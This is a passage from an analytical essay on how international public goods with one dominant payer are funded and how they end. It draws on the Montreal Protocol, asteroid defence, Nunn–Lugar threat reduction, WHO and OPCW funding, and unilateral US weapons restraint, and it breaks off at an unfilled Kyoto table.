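A formula also can't make anyone pay. Olson and Zeckhauser compared what 97 United Nations members owed with what they contributed in 1961, and found that larger economies tended to meet their quotas more fully, even though members that fell behind could lose prestige and membership rights. The Fund is equally vulnerable to a large donor changing its mind. In *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol*, E&E News judged that the United States was unlikely to leave the treaty, partly because leaving could hurt American companies, but that cuts to international funding could hobble it.

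### Making it expensive to stay out

The Montreal Protocol also put pressure on countries that had not joined. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members later also stopped importing non-members' refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs. A country outside the treaty avoided the cost of compliance but lost customers and suppliers.

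The size of that loss depends on how many others have joined. Suppose compliance would cost a country 10, and losing all its foreign trade in these goods would cost it 30. If members account for a tenth of that trade, staying out costs 3 and is the cheaper choice. Once they account for more than a third, joining is cheaper, and each new member increases the pressure on the rest. To avoid starting with too few members, the negotiators set the treaty to take effect only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

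The treaty now has 198 members, every country that could join. Not all of that membership can be attributed to the trade measures, because the Fund began at almost the same time. China and India had home markets large enough to make their own CFCs and refrigerators without much foreign trade, so the ban was less of a threat to them than to small countries. They joined after the richer members had agreed to help with the cost.

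Members have used the same method since. In 1997 they banned trade in methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, with countries that had not accepted controls on it. In 2025 they suspended trade in another group of refrigerants with North Korea, the first time they had done this to a fellow member for breaking the rules. The trade ban in the 2016 Kigali Amendment on HFCs does not start until 2033, and 25 members had not ratified the amendment by July 2026. Those missing ratifications are consistent with trade bans encouraging countries to join, but they are weak evidence because the amendment is also the newest.

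Trade measures make it worthwhile for other countries to pay for their own cuts. They cost the organiser little, though they also raise no money. But they work only if members control something outsiders want to buy or sell, so no comparable ban could make a country help search for asteroids.

### Dividing the work on asteroids

In December 2013 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed two groups for planetary defence. The International Asteroid Warning Network shares observations and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to plan possible deflections. Neither has its own money for telescopes or spacecraft, so each agency pays for whatever it decides to do.

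Under the best-shot rule, a second deflection mission adds nothing if the first succeeds, but a second agency can still contribute by doing a different job. NASA and ESA originally planned DART as half of a joint experiment, in which NASA would hit Dimorphos while a European spacecraft already there observed the impact. European ministers declined to fund their half in 2016 and NASA went ahead alone, which is unusually clear evidence of unilateral provision.

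Europe rejoined the effort in 2019 with a mission called Hera, which launched in October 2024 to measure the mass of Dimorphos and examine the damage from DART's impact. Engineers need this information to predict how far a similar collision would push another asteroid. Hera cost about €363 million in new funding, slightly more than DART. Although NASA had already shown that a collision works, ESA had good reasons to pay for Hera, because the measurements were still missing and ESA places its contracts with companies in the countries that contribute. In November 2025 European ministers also backed Ramses, the kind of new mission to Apophis that NASA had been unable to afford.

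China belongs to both groups but is planning its own deflection test. Chinese officials have announced plans to crash a spacecraft into a small asteroid in about 2027 while a second spacecraft observes. The test would largely repeat DART and Hera, so it would add less knowledge than a new kind of mission. But it would give a second country experience of deflection, which would be useful if the first country's rocket failed or its government refused to act. American spending may have encouraged the Chinese test through rivalry, but the United States did not recruit China as a partner. American law has restricted NASA's dealings with China since 2011, and China has its own reasons to want the technology, including prestige.

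### When a threat to stop is believable

A state that pays for nearly everything may struggle to make others pay by threatening to stop, because it would lose too much by carrying out the threat. In the Atlantis example, if Little Atlantis believed the threat, it would buy two units for itself, and Big Atlantis would get benefits worth 105 without paying. But if Little Atlantis bought nothing, Big Atlantis would have to choose between no protection and a net gain of 75 from buying three units, so it would pay. Threats to end Nunn–Lugar aid were hard to believe for the same reason.

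Olson and Zeckhauser thought the United States was in this position in NATO. If it cut its defence spending to nothing, it might lose its independence to the Soviet Union, and no later saving could make up for that. They added that a large ally gains little from getting a small ally to pay more, because the small ally has little to contribute. Zeckhauser later acknowledged that the largest ally can push smaller ones to spend more, but he expected this to work best when the sums are small.

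A threat to stop paying is believable when the payer would be better off stopping. The United States could more credibly threaten to stop searching for asteroids than to stop guarding bomb material against theft, because the remaining search is worth only about as much to Americans as it costs them. But the threat would achieve little unless other countries valued the search enough to replace the missing money, and few would gain as much from it as the United States. The threat would also be weaker once NASA had nearly finished NEO Surveyor, since most of the money would already be spent.

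A government can also make a threat believable by limiting its own ability to back down. In 1999 the US Congress agreed to pay $926 million of the country's debts to the United Nations, but made much of the money conditional on a lower American share of the budget. American diplomats could truthfully say that they had no power to pay without a deal. The threat was also believable because the United States had already gone years without paying in full. In December 2000 the other members cut the maximum share from 25 to 22 per cent and took on the difference themselves.

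Other governments may also come to doubt that the payer values the protection as much as they had assumed. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035, after President Trump had repeatedly questioned whether the United States would defend allies that spent too little. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also gave European governments a strong reason to spend more, but Trump's doubts probably had some effect. They could do so only because the United States can keep its promise to fight for one ally and withhold it from another, which it cannot do with asteroid detection.

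## How programmes with one main payer end

A payer that threatens to stop usually wants the programme to continue with others paying more. But programmes also stop when nobody is bargaining. The recipient may refuse to let the payer in. The payer may prefer to spend its money elsewhere, may leave the body that does the work or stop funding it, or may let the work run down without ever deciding to end it. All of these have happened to American-funded protection since 2012, and other countries have seldom replaced everything that was lost.

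### Russia stops letting Americans in

Nunn–Lugar work in Russia depended on the umbrella agreement of 1992, which was due to expire in June 2013. In mid-2012 the United States proposed an extension on mostly the same terms. Nikitin and Woolf explain that by then Russia could pay for much of the work itself. It also seemed unwilling to let American contractors into sensitive military sites, even if that meant losing American funding. In October 2012 Russian officials indicated they were prepared to let the agreement lapse. The following March the Pentagon told Congress that without new legal protections it would have to start closing projects.

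On 14 June 2013 the two governments signed a narrower replacement, based on an agreement that European donors had used for a decade. Russia's defence ministry took no part in it, which ended American help with destroying long-range missiles and with moving and guarding warheads. Joint work on destroying chemical weapons also stopped. The two countries kept working together on guarding nuclear material, converting research reactors and dismantling old submarines.

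The loss in 2013 was limited, because the missile and warhead projects were already winding down. The more important work on nuclear material continued, but most of it lasted only another 18 months. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the House passed a defence bill that would have barred threat reduction spending in Russia until Russian forces left Ukraine. That December, Russia itself ended most of the remaining cooperation.

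Russia took over the work, but the Americans who used to check it can no longer visit most of the sites. American money bought access while Russia was poor but much less once Russia recovered, even though a stolen bomb would have been just as dangerous to Americans. The United States might have kept more access by offering something else, such as the visits to American facilities that some Russian officials had wanted. The conflict over Ukraine would probably have ended the cooperation anyway.

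### The payer's priorities change

CTR continued after its work in Russia ended because it had expanded into other countries. By 2013 the Pentagon was spending about as much of the programme's money outside the former Soviet Union as inside it, and work on dangerous pathogens made up nearly 60 per cent of the 2014 budget request.

The Pentagon's budget request for CTR fell from $519 million in 2013 to $221 million for 2027, according to the *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The NNSA figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

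| Programme | 2026 enacted ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR | 282.8 | 221.3 | −22% |
| NNSA: removing and reducing bomb material | 328.0 | 265.8 | −19% |
| NNSA: guarding material and stopping smuggling | 525.3 | 390.6 | −26% |
| NNSA: counterterrorism and emergency response | 531.5 | 685.6 | +29% |
| NNSA: American nuclear weapons | 20,378 | 27,441 | +35% |

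A shortage of money doesn't explain the cuts. The first three programmes would lose $258 million between them, while spending on American nuclear weapons would rise by $7.1 billion. NNSA's nonproliferation account would grow by 1 per cent overall, but money within it would shift from preventing theft towards dealing with an attack. The emergency programme includes the team that guards events such as the 2026 World Cup against nuclear threats.

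The cuts are less severe than they look in the table. NNSA attributes the fall in spending on guarding material to money left over from 2026, when Congress provided more than the administration had requested. Spending on removing uranium from other countries would nearly double, so the cuts in that part of the budget would come from other work, such as converting reactors.

The Pentagon justifies its CTR request as a way to "increase burden sharing with allies and partners". It uses the same sentence for several other programmes and names no ally that has agreed to take over CTR's work. It also wants to spend about 50% more on training with friendly foreign forces, mainly to hold more exercises in the Indo-Pacific.

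By mid-July 2026 Congress had done little to resist the cuts to nonproliferation programmes and staff. Some senators had asked about them at a hearing, but the armed services committees of both chambers had backed the total amount requested for nonproliferation.

### Leaving an institution, or staying without paying

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Trump had begun the same process in 2020, but President Biden cancelled it before it took effect. WHO lost its largest donor, which left without paying about $260 million in dues. The other members replaced some of the money. In May 2025 they agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent, and China promised $500 million over five years. WHO still cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

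The Big and Little Atlantis example predicts this kind of partial replacement, because the smaller ally buys some defence of its own once the larger one stops.

The closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) prompted less of a response. USAID had funded American smallpox work in Africa in the 1960s and later paid for disease surveillance and outbreak response in poorer countries, which also protected richer ones. The administration cancelled more than four fifths of USAID's programmes and closed the agency in July 2025, leaving the State Department to run the remaining programmes. Other large donors were also cutting aid. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would reduce its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income to pay for defence.

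The United States still belongs to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors verify that countries destroy their chemical weapons, but it has not paid most of its dues for 2026. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the agency was missing a quarter of its €83 million ($91 million) budget. Its head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) contains a letter from experts who put the unpaid US dues at $17 million, which is about three quarters of the shortfall, or 5 cents per American.

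The pause could interrupt the inspectors' work in Syria. In May 2026 they confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical weapons left over from Bashar al-Assad's government, which fell in 2024. By late September Syria had destroyed just over half of them under supervision, and teams were searching for more. Koblentz (2026) points out in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Assad kept using chemical weapons after inspectors had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile in 2014. An unfinished search could therefore leave usable weapons behind.

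The State Department told the Washington Post that it supports the OPCW's mission but regularly assesses whether the agency manages American money responsibly, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). The United States had, however, voted for the budget it is not paying. In October, Stricker noted in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) that the State Department had identified the two affected agencies as directly advancing American national security, so the private benefit to the United States was not in dispute, at least officially.

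The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites in some 180 countries, has a similar problem with two payers. Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the United States and China together account for 45 per cent of its budget and that both have increasingly paid late. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon.

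Other members can find arrears harder to deal with than a departure. When a state leaves, the others know the money has gone and can divide the bill again. When a state stays but hasn't paid, it might still pay next month, so a government that covers the gap may only be saving the debtor money. That may be why other members had not made up the OPCW's shortfall by late November. Late payers do sometimes pay, and in August the administration told Congress that it planned to pay the United Nations $850 million of the $5 billion it owed, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026).

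### A cut that Congress refused

In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut NASA's budget for 2026 by 24 per cent, which would be the largest one-year cut in the agency's history. The science budget would fall by 47 per cent, and NASA drew up plans to shut down 19 missions already in flight.

Asteroid work would have fared better than most. The request included $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, but it would have cancelled OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft already on its way to study the asteroid Apophis around the time of its close pass in 2029. Europe's Ramses mission to Apophis could have made some of the same observations.

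Congress rejected nearly all the cuts. In January 2026 the House voted 397 to 28, and the Senate 82 to 15, for a bill that gave NASA $24.4 billion, 1.7 per cent less than the year before. Science received $7.25 billion, a cut of 1 per cent. NEO Surveyor got $300 million, and OSIRIS-APEX got $20 million to continue.

Congress also tried to make sure that NASA would spend the money. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, had called the sums Congress provides a "ceiling, not a floor". In 2025 the administration had tried to cancel State Department and USAID funds too late in the budget year for Congress to act. The new law therefore required NASA to spend "no less than" the stated amount on each division of its science programme. Kiraly found no sign that the administration had withheld money from science missions in 2025.

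For 2027 the administration again proposed deep cuts to NASA's science but spared the NEO Surveyor telescope. Congressional appropriators proposed about 5 per cent less for the telescope than in 2026.

### Losses that nobody votes for

Congress restored NASA's money but not its staff. About 4,000 civil servants had accepted paid leave followed by resignation, and by January 2026 the agency had fewer employees than in July 1960. Contractors had also laid off or reassigned thousands of people. Some of the scientists and engineers who left will not come back, and the planetary defence office was so small that almost any departure would hurt its work.

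Inflation has had a slower effect. NASA's budget has barely grown since 2022, and its science programme can now buy about as much as it could in 2016. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a flat budget loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years. The proposed 47 per cent cut prompted nearly 85,000 messages to Congress, but a flat budget gives supporters much less to protest against. No other country's space agency has a reason to step in either, because the American programme still exists.

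Neglect of this kind mainly delays the asteroid search, since the catalogue remains useful even if it grows slowly. Neglect does more damage to protection that needs constant upkeep, such as the alarms and cameras at Russian nuclear sites.

### Why success weakens support

Spending less after a success sometimes makes sense. Once smallpox was gone, nobody needed to keep searching for patients. The search for large asteroids is also worth less to the payer now that NASA has found most of them.

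Guards and inspectors are different, because the danger returns when they leave. At a well-guarded store like those in the Nunn–Lugar example, with a 0.1 per cent annual chance of theft, the chance of ten years without a theft is 99 per cent. If thieves had never been interested in the store, it would be 100 per cent. We can therefore learn almost nothing from ten years without a theft about whether the guards are necessary, but a legislator looking for savings can easily conclude that they are not.

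The only direct way to find out whether guards are needed is to remove them, which is dangerous. Supporters can instead use indirect evidence, such as attempted thefts, failed security tests or what happened at similar sites without protection. The chemical weapons found in Syria in 2026, the same year the United States fell behind on its dues, are evidence of this kind.

### Depending on one payer

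Suppose a state that pays for everything has a 5 per cent chance of stopping in any year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one lapse is 64 per cent. If two states could each pay the full cost, and their decisions were independent, protection would lapse only when both stopped in the same year. The chance of that within 20 years is about 5 per cent. But if the programme needs both contributions, the chance of a lapse is 87 per cent.

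Sharing the bill therefore makes protection more reliable only when one payer can cover for another. The IAEA shares its costs widely, but it still runs short when its two largest contributors pay late. Governments' decisions are also not fully independent. The United States and Britain cut aid within months of each other, when WHO and other health programmes needed new donors.

Money isn't always enough to replace the main payer. If NASA stopped surveying the sky, another agency would need telescopes and trained staff, and building a space telescope takes years. The law can also be an obstacle. Until Congress allowed it in 2009, the Pentagon could not simply accept other countries' money for CTR projects.

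### What keeps programmes going

Congress supported threat reduction under presidents of both parties for more than two decades, and generally increased its funding until spending began to fall after 2013. In 2008 it removed a rule that had limited CTR projects outside the former Soviet Union to short-term emergencies. The programme lasted partly because it expanded to address new dangers. The new work kept its staff and legal powers in place, but did not keep Americans at the Russian sites where the programme had begun.

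Support from both American parties did not protect funding for the chemical weapons inspectors. American officials helped to draft the chemical weapons treaty under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush, and a Republican Senate approved it in 1997. But the executive branch sends the payments. Congress can overrule a president who asks for less money, as it did for NASA, but it has more trouble when the president doesn't spend what it provides.

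NASA also had political support that the inspectors lacked, because its budget pays for jobs across the United States, while inspectors based in The Hague bring few jobs to any American district. Kiraly thanks several members of Congress for protecting that budget, including Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, whose state has the laboratory that managed DART, and Representative Dale Strong of Alabama, whose district includes a large NASA centre. Asteroid detection benefited from this support even though most of the jobs were in other kinds of work.

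Some international bodies kept their American money. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) found that contributions to the Great Lakes Fishery Commission continued at about their usual level in 2025, while many other organisations lost theirs. The commission controls the sea lamprey, a parasite that kills fish in lakes the United States shares with Canada. A single case proves little, but it fits Olson's theory, since Americans receive a large share of the benefit and the people who fish there can see it.

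## Paying money versus giving up an advantage

The programmes described so far cost the United States money but barely reduced its power. Threat reduction took so little of the defence budget that paying for it barely weakened the country against its rivals. The 1978 aerosol ban involved a real commercial sacrifice. Restraint, such as not building, testing or keeping a weapon, may save money but can leave a rival stronger, as would happen to a leading AI power that slowed down alone.

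### Relative gains

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states care less about whether they will both gain from cooperation than about who will gain more, because a rival may later use its larger gain against them. Joseph Grieco brought the argument into game theory in 1988 with what CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations* calls an amended prisoner's dilemma. A simple version is

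*U* = *G* − *wR*

where *U* is the state's payoff, *G* is its own gain, *R* is its rival's gain, and *w* is the weight it puts on the rival's gain, between 0 and 1. Grieco's own formula subtracts a multiple *k* of the gap between the two gains. It ranks choices in the same order if *w* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

Suppose the protection costs 50 and is worth 60 to the first state and 25 to the second, its rival. If the first state pays, it gains 10 and its rival gains 25. Its payoff is then 10 − 25*w*, where *w* is the weight it puts on its rival's gain. The payoff is 10 when *w* is 0, zero when *w* is 0.4 and −5 when *w* is 0.6. If *w* is above 0.4, the first state will refuse to buy the protection, even though it is worth more to that state than the price.

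It makes more sense for *R* to include only the gains that the rival could turn into power than to include all of them. Taken literally, the formula counts every Russian saved from an asteroid as an American loss. Waltz's worry was narrower, since being safe from asteroids doesn't make a country a more dangerous enemy. With *R* limited in this way, spending and restraint differ even when their direct cost to the payer is the same. In the table below, each option gives the first state benefits of 60 at a direct cost of 10.

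| | Own gain | Rival's gain in power | Payoff at *w* = 0 | At *w* = 0.5 | At *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Giving up a weapon the rival keeps | 50 | 80 | 50 | 10 | −30 |
| Giving up a weapon the rival also gives up | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Giving up the weapon unilaterally fails at any weight above 0.625. The last row shows why a state in this position cares so much whether its rival follows and whether it would know if the rival cheated.

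Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argued that they matter much less when more states are involved. Suppose a state has five equal rivals and divides its weight evenly among them. A deal that brings it 10 and one partner 25 now has a payoff of 10 − 5*w*, which is positive at any weight up to 1, because the state gains ground on the other four. According to CORDIS, this result fails for public goods. In this example, a public good that gives all five rivals 25 returns the payoff to 10 − 25*w*. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected more broadly that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it.

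Robert Keohane, a leading theorist of international institutions, objected that the weight governments give to relative gains isn't fixed. They care much more when they expect a partner to use those gains against them. After 1945 the United States helped western Europe and Japan to recover, although both then grew faster than it did. Keohane's objection seems right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because anyone can explain any decision afterwards by choosing a suitable weight. The weight was surely high in the Cold War cases, and Snidal's reassurance hardly applies to them because there were only two superpowers.

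### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, regardless of what the Soviet Union did. He added toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970. Over the next three years the country destroyed its entire stockpile, though it continued to research defences.

*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the American germ weapons programme had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years of work when Nixon ended it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep offensive germ weapons. But germs take days to act and depend on the weather, and the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons are also cheap, so a country that could afford a nuclear arsenal had more to lose from their spread than most, and discouraging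 everyone from making them could improve its relative position. Nixon kept America's chemical weapons, which the armed forces valued more.

The Soviet Union publicly followed by signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until Boris Yeltsin became president.

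Foreign governments had little chance of detecting the cheating from outside, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Secrecy also made honest restraint hard to believe, since neither side could check the other's laboratories. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement.

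The Soviet Union kept and improved biological weapons after the United States had given them up, which is what relative-gains theorists fear. But it is hard to point to a dispute in which these weapons helped the Soviet Union. American nuclear forces still deterred their use, and they harmed the people of Sverdlovsk more than they harmed any American.

### Two presidents disarm without a treaty

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, and remove short-range weapons from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar Soviet promises eight days later, whereas the START treaty had taken nine years to negotiate. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and somewhat extended the Soviet promises in January 1992.

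These promises became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that they took perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons out of service, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals so far.

The American weapons had just lost most of their military value. They were in Europe mainly to stop an invasion by the Soviet Union and its allies, but that alliance had dissolved in July 1991 and Germany had reunited. A shell fired from western Germany would have landed in Germany or in a country that no longer wanted to fight. The United States kept its air-dropped bombs, which had a longer reach, in Europe.

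Bush also stood to gain much if Gorbachev followed. The Soviet Union had many more of these weapons, they were small enough to steal, and some were in republics that were about to become independent. The August coup had made officials in Washington worry about who controlled them, including the senators behind Nunn–Lugar. If both sides kept their promises, the United States would gain in both absolute and relative terms, though Bush made his own cuts without waiting for an answer. By mid-1992 Russia had brought the short-range weapons back from the other republics.

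The promises included no inspections, so neither side could properly check the other's cuts, and nobody outside Russia knows exactly what it destroyed. American officials have since accused Russia of keeping some weapons it had promised to eliminate. Outside estimates usually put its short-range warheads at 1,000 to 2,000 today, compared with about 200 for the United States. After its conventional forces weakened, Russia valued these weapons more than the Soviet Union had in 1991. Because the promises were not legally binding, other governments had no legal means of making Russia keep the remaining ones.

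### A pledge not to smash satellites

A missile that hits a satellite breaks it into fragments, which can orbit for decades and damage any country's spacecraft. China's test in 2007 produced more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Nobody has a way to remove them. Russia's test in November 2021 added more than 1,800 pieces. In April 2022, the United States became the first country to promise not to carry out destructive tests of "direct-ascent" anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from the ground or an aircraft to their target.

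The United States gave up very little by pledging not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. It had not destroyed a satellite this way since 2008, and SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) describes the pledge as making official what had been implicit policy since then. The Foundation, which campaigns for safer use of space, argues that such missiles make poor weapons anyway, because everyone can see who fired, the debris threatens the attacker's own satellites, and destroying one satellite matters less when a network has hundreds. Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* reaches a similar judgement. The pledge also leaves the United States free to develop the missiles, fire them at an empty point in space and use them in a war.

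In this case, restraint gave the United States an advantage over its rivals. American forces depend heavily on satellites, so the Foundation expects that debris would hurt the United States more than its rivals. The Pentagon strongly supported the pledge.

By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same promise, but most had nothing to give up. Of the first seven countries to make it, only the United States had shown that it could destroy a satellite, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests* (2022). The UN General Assembly backed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9. SpaceNews (2023) reported that China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. These three are the only countries besides the United States that have carried out such tests.

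No country is known to have destroyed a satellite in a test since 2021, which is weak evidence that the pledge works. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) counts 16 destructive tests since 1968, or about three a decade. If tests occurred at random at that rate, the chance of none in five years would be about 22 per cent.

Cheating on the pledge would be obvious. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", and American trackers counted 1,500 fragments on the day of the Russian test. But the rivalry has moved to weapons that the pledge doesn't cover. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it operates weapons in orbit, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). A month later China fired a weapon from a satellite for the first time, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen'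 weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the test left no dangerous debris. Such a test is much easier to hide than one that makes thousands of fragments, and an American admiral said that China had tried to hide it, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026).

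Any president could also drop the pledge, because Congress has never made it law. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* notes that Congress did bind a president once, in 1985, by barring American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. A year later President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. In July 2026 American diplomats gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and none of them mentioned the pledge.

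### The Baruch Plan, an offer with conditions

In 1946 the United States had something far more valuable to give up, its monopoly on atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. The plan built on a US government study, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report expressed doubt that inspectors could police national atomic plants and proposed that an international authority own all the material that could go into a bomb. Baruch added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to a history published by Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant.

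The United States offered to reduce its arsenal in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was in place, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before a system of control was set up.

Each government asked the other to take the greater risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have submitted to international control while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. When governments care a great deal about a rival's gains, each order is unacceptable to one side, even if both would prefer a world without the bomb.

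The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. On 30 December the commission approved it ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as "a dead letter" by early 1947.

Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's files, which show that he and Molotov worked carefully on the Soviet position and in November 1946 agreed to propose permanent international inspection. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its first one in 1949. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet case at the UN, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would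 never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up his. A recollection that late is not proof, but the crash programme supports it.

The conditions protected the American monopoly during the talks. They also meant that the plan would restrain no one unless the rival accepted, whereas Nixon and Bush could begin destroying weapons at once.

### Do states give up only what they no longer value?

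A sceptic can read these cases as evidence that powerful states renounce only weapons they have stopped wanting.

| Case | Military value to the United States | Did rivals follow? | Could others see cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons, 1969 | moderate, with nuclear weapons as a substitute | in public only | hardly at all |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | high until 1989, then low | largely | only in part |
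| Satellite-destroying tests, 2022 | low | no | almost at once |
| Atomic monopoly, 1946 (offered) | very high | no agreement | only with intrusive controls |

The pattern supports the sceptic. The United States acted alone on the first three and attached strict conditions to the fourth. Nixon kept chemical weapons and Bush kept air-dropped bombs, which also supports the sceptic. The Lowy Institute's article describes a similar pattern in current talks about space, where Russia and China want a treaty against weapons in orbit and the United States prefers rules about behaviour. It argues that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values.

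But the objection becomes circular if the only evidence that a state had stopped valuing a weapon is that it gave the weapon up. The germ programme is the best case against the objection, because there is evidence of the weapons' value apart from the decision to give them up. They had begun to work, and the country's most senior officers wanted to keep the option. Nixon gave up weapons with real military value, although American security did not depend on them.

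"No longer valued" also covers two situations. A weapon may be useless, in which case its owner loses nothing by renouncing it and probably changes little. Or it may be useful to its owner but more harmful in other hands, so the owner is better off if nobody has it. Germ weapons fit the second description, and so did short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, when Washington was more worried by the Soviet ones than reassured by its own. In such a case, a state can have a selfish reason to give up the weapon first, if its example or its offer has some chance of changing what others do.

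Giving up weapons that a military hardly needs can still protect people. Thousands of nuclear shells and warheads can no longer be stolen, which is a large benefit even though the generals had little use for them. But the record contains no case in which the United States, alone and without conditions, gave up a weapon on which its lead over a rival depended.

### An asteroid defence that cost its builder its lead in missiles

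Suppose that the only rocket able to deflect a large asteroid used its builder's best missile technology, and that other governments would tolerate it only if they could study the designs. By the earlier estimate, a search for large asteroids with a 50% chance of deflecting them was worth about $300 million a year to Americans. If the deflector cost $100 million a year and gave away no secrets, the United States would gain $200 million a year from building it, however much weight it gave to a rival's power.

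Now suppose the designs are worth $500 million a year to a rival's missile forces. The direct cost and the danger from asteroids are unchanged, but the payoff in millions of dollars is now 200 − 500*w*, which is negative at any weight above 0.4. At a weight of 0.5, the United States loses the equivalent of $50 million a year by protecting everyone, including itself.

The answer would change if astronomers found a large asteroid with a 1 per cent chance of impact. On the same assumptions as before, the expected loss would be 340,000 American lives, worth about $4.7 trillion. A deflection attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success would then be worth more than $2 trillion, far more than a missile lead. A government might therefore keep its designs secret until such an asteroid was found, though it would lose some warning time.

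The United States could instead ask the rival to open its designs in return. If that cut the rival's net gain to $200 million a year, the American payoff at a weight of 0.5 would be at least $100 million, and the deflector would be worth building. The rival might hold back its best work, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. But a country has to fly a new missile before relying on it, and other countries can track the flight, so a better missile would be harder to hide than anthrax in a vaccine plant.

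## When the leading state refused to pay, or paid and failed

Most of the programmes described so far received American money and achieved at least part of their purpose. These cases alone can't show whether the money caused the success, because programmes that failed may also have had a rich payer. For comparison, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change is the closest match to the ozone treaty, and the malaria campaign of 1955 to 1969 is the closest match to the smallpox campaign. Pandemic preparedness is a third case, in which the United States has an obvious interest in paying but has seldom paid much in advance.

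### Kyoto: the same state and the opposite decision

Protecting the climate, like protecting the ozone layer, is an aggregate-effort good. At Kyoto in December 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–12. The American target was 7 per cent, and developing countries had no limits. Earlier that year the Senate had resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed anyway but never sent the treaty to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

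Sunstein compiled the following estimates from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They are in billions of 1990 dollars.

| | United States acting alone | United States under the treaty | World under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
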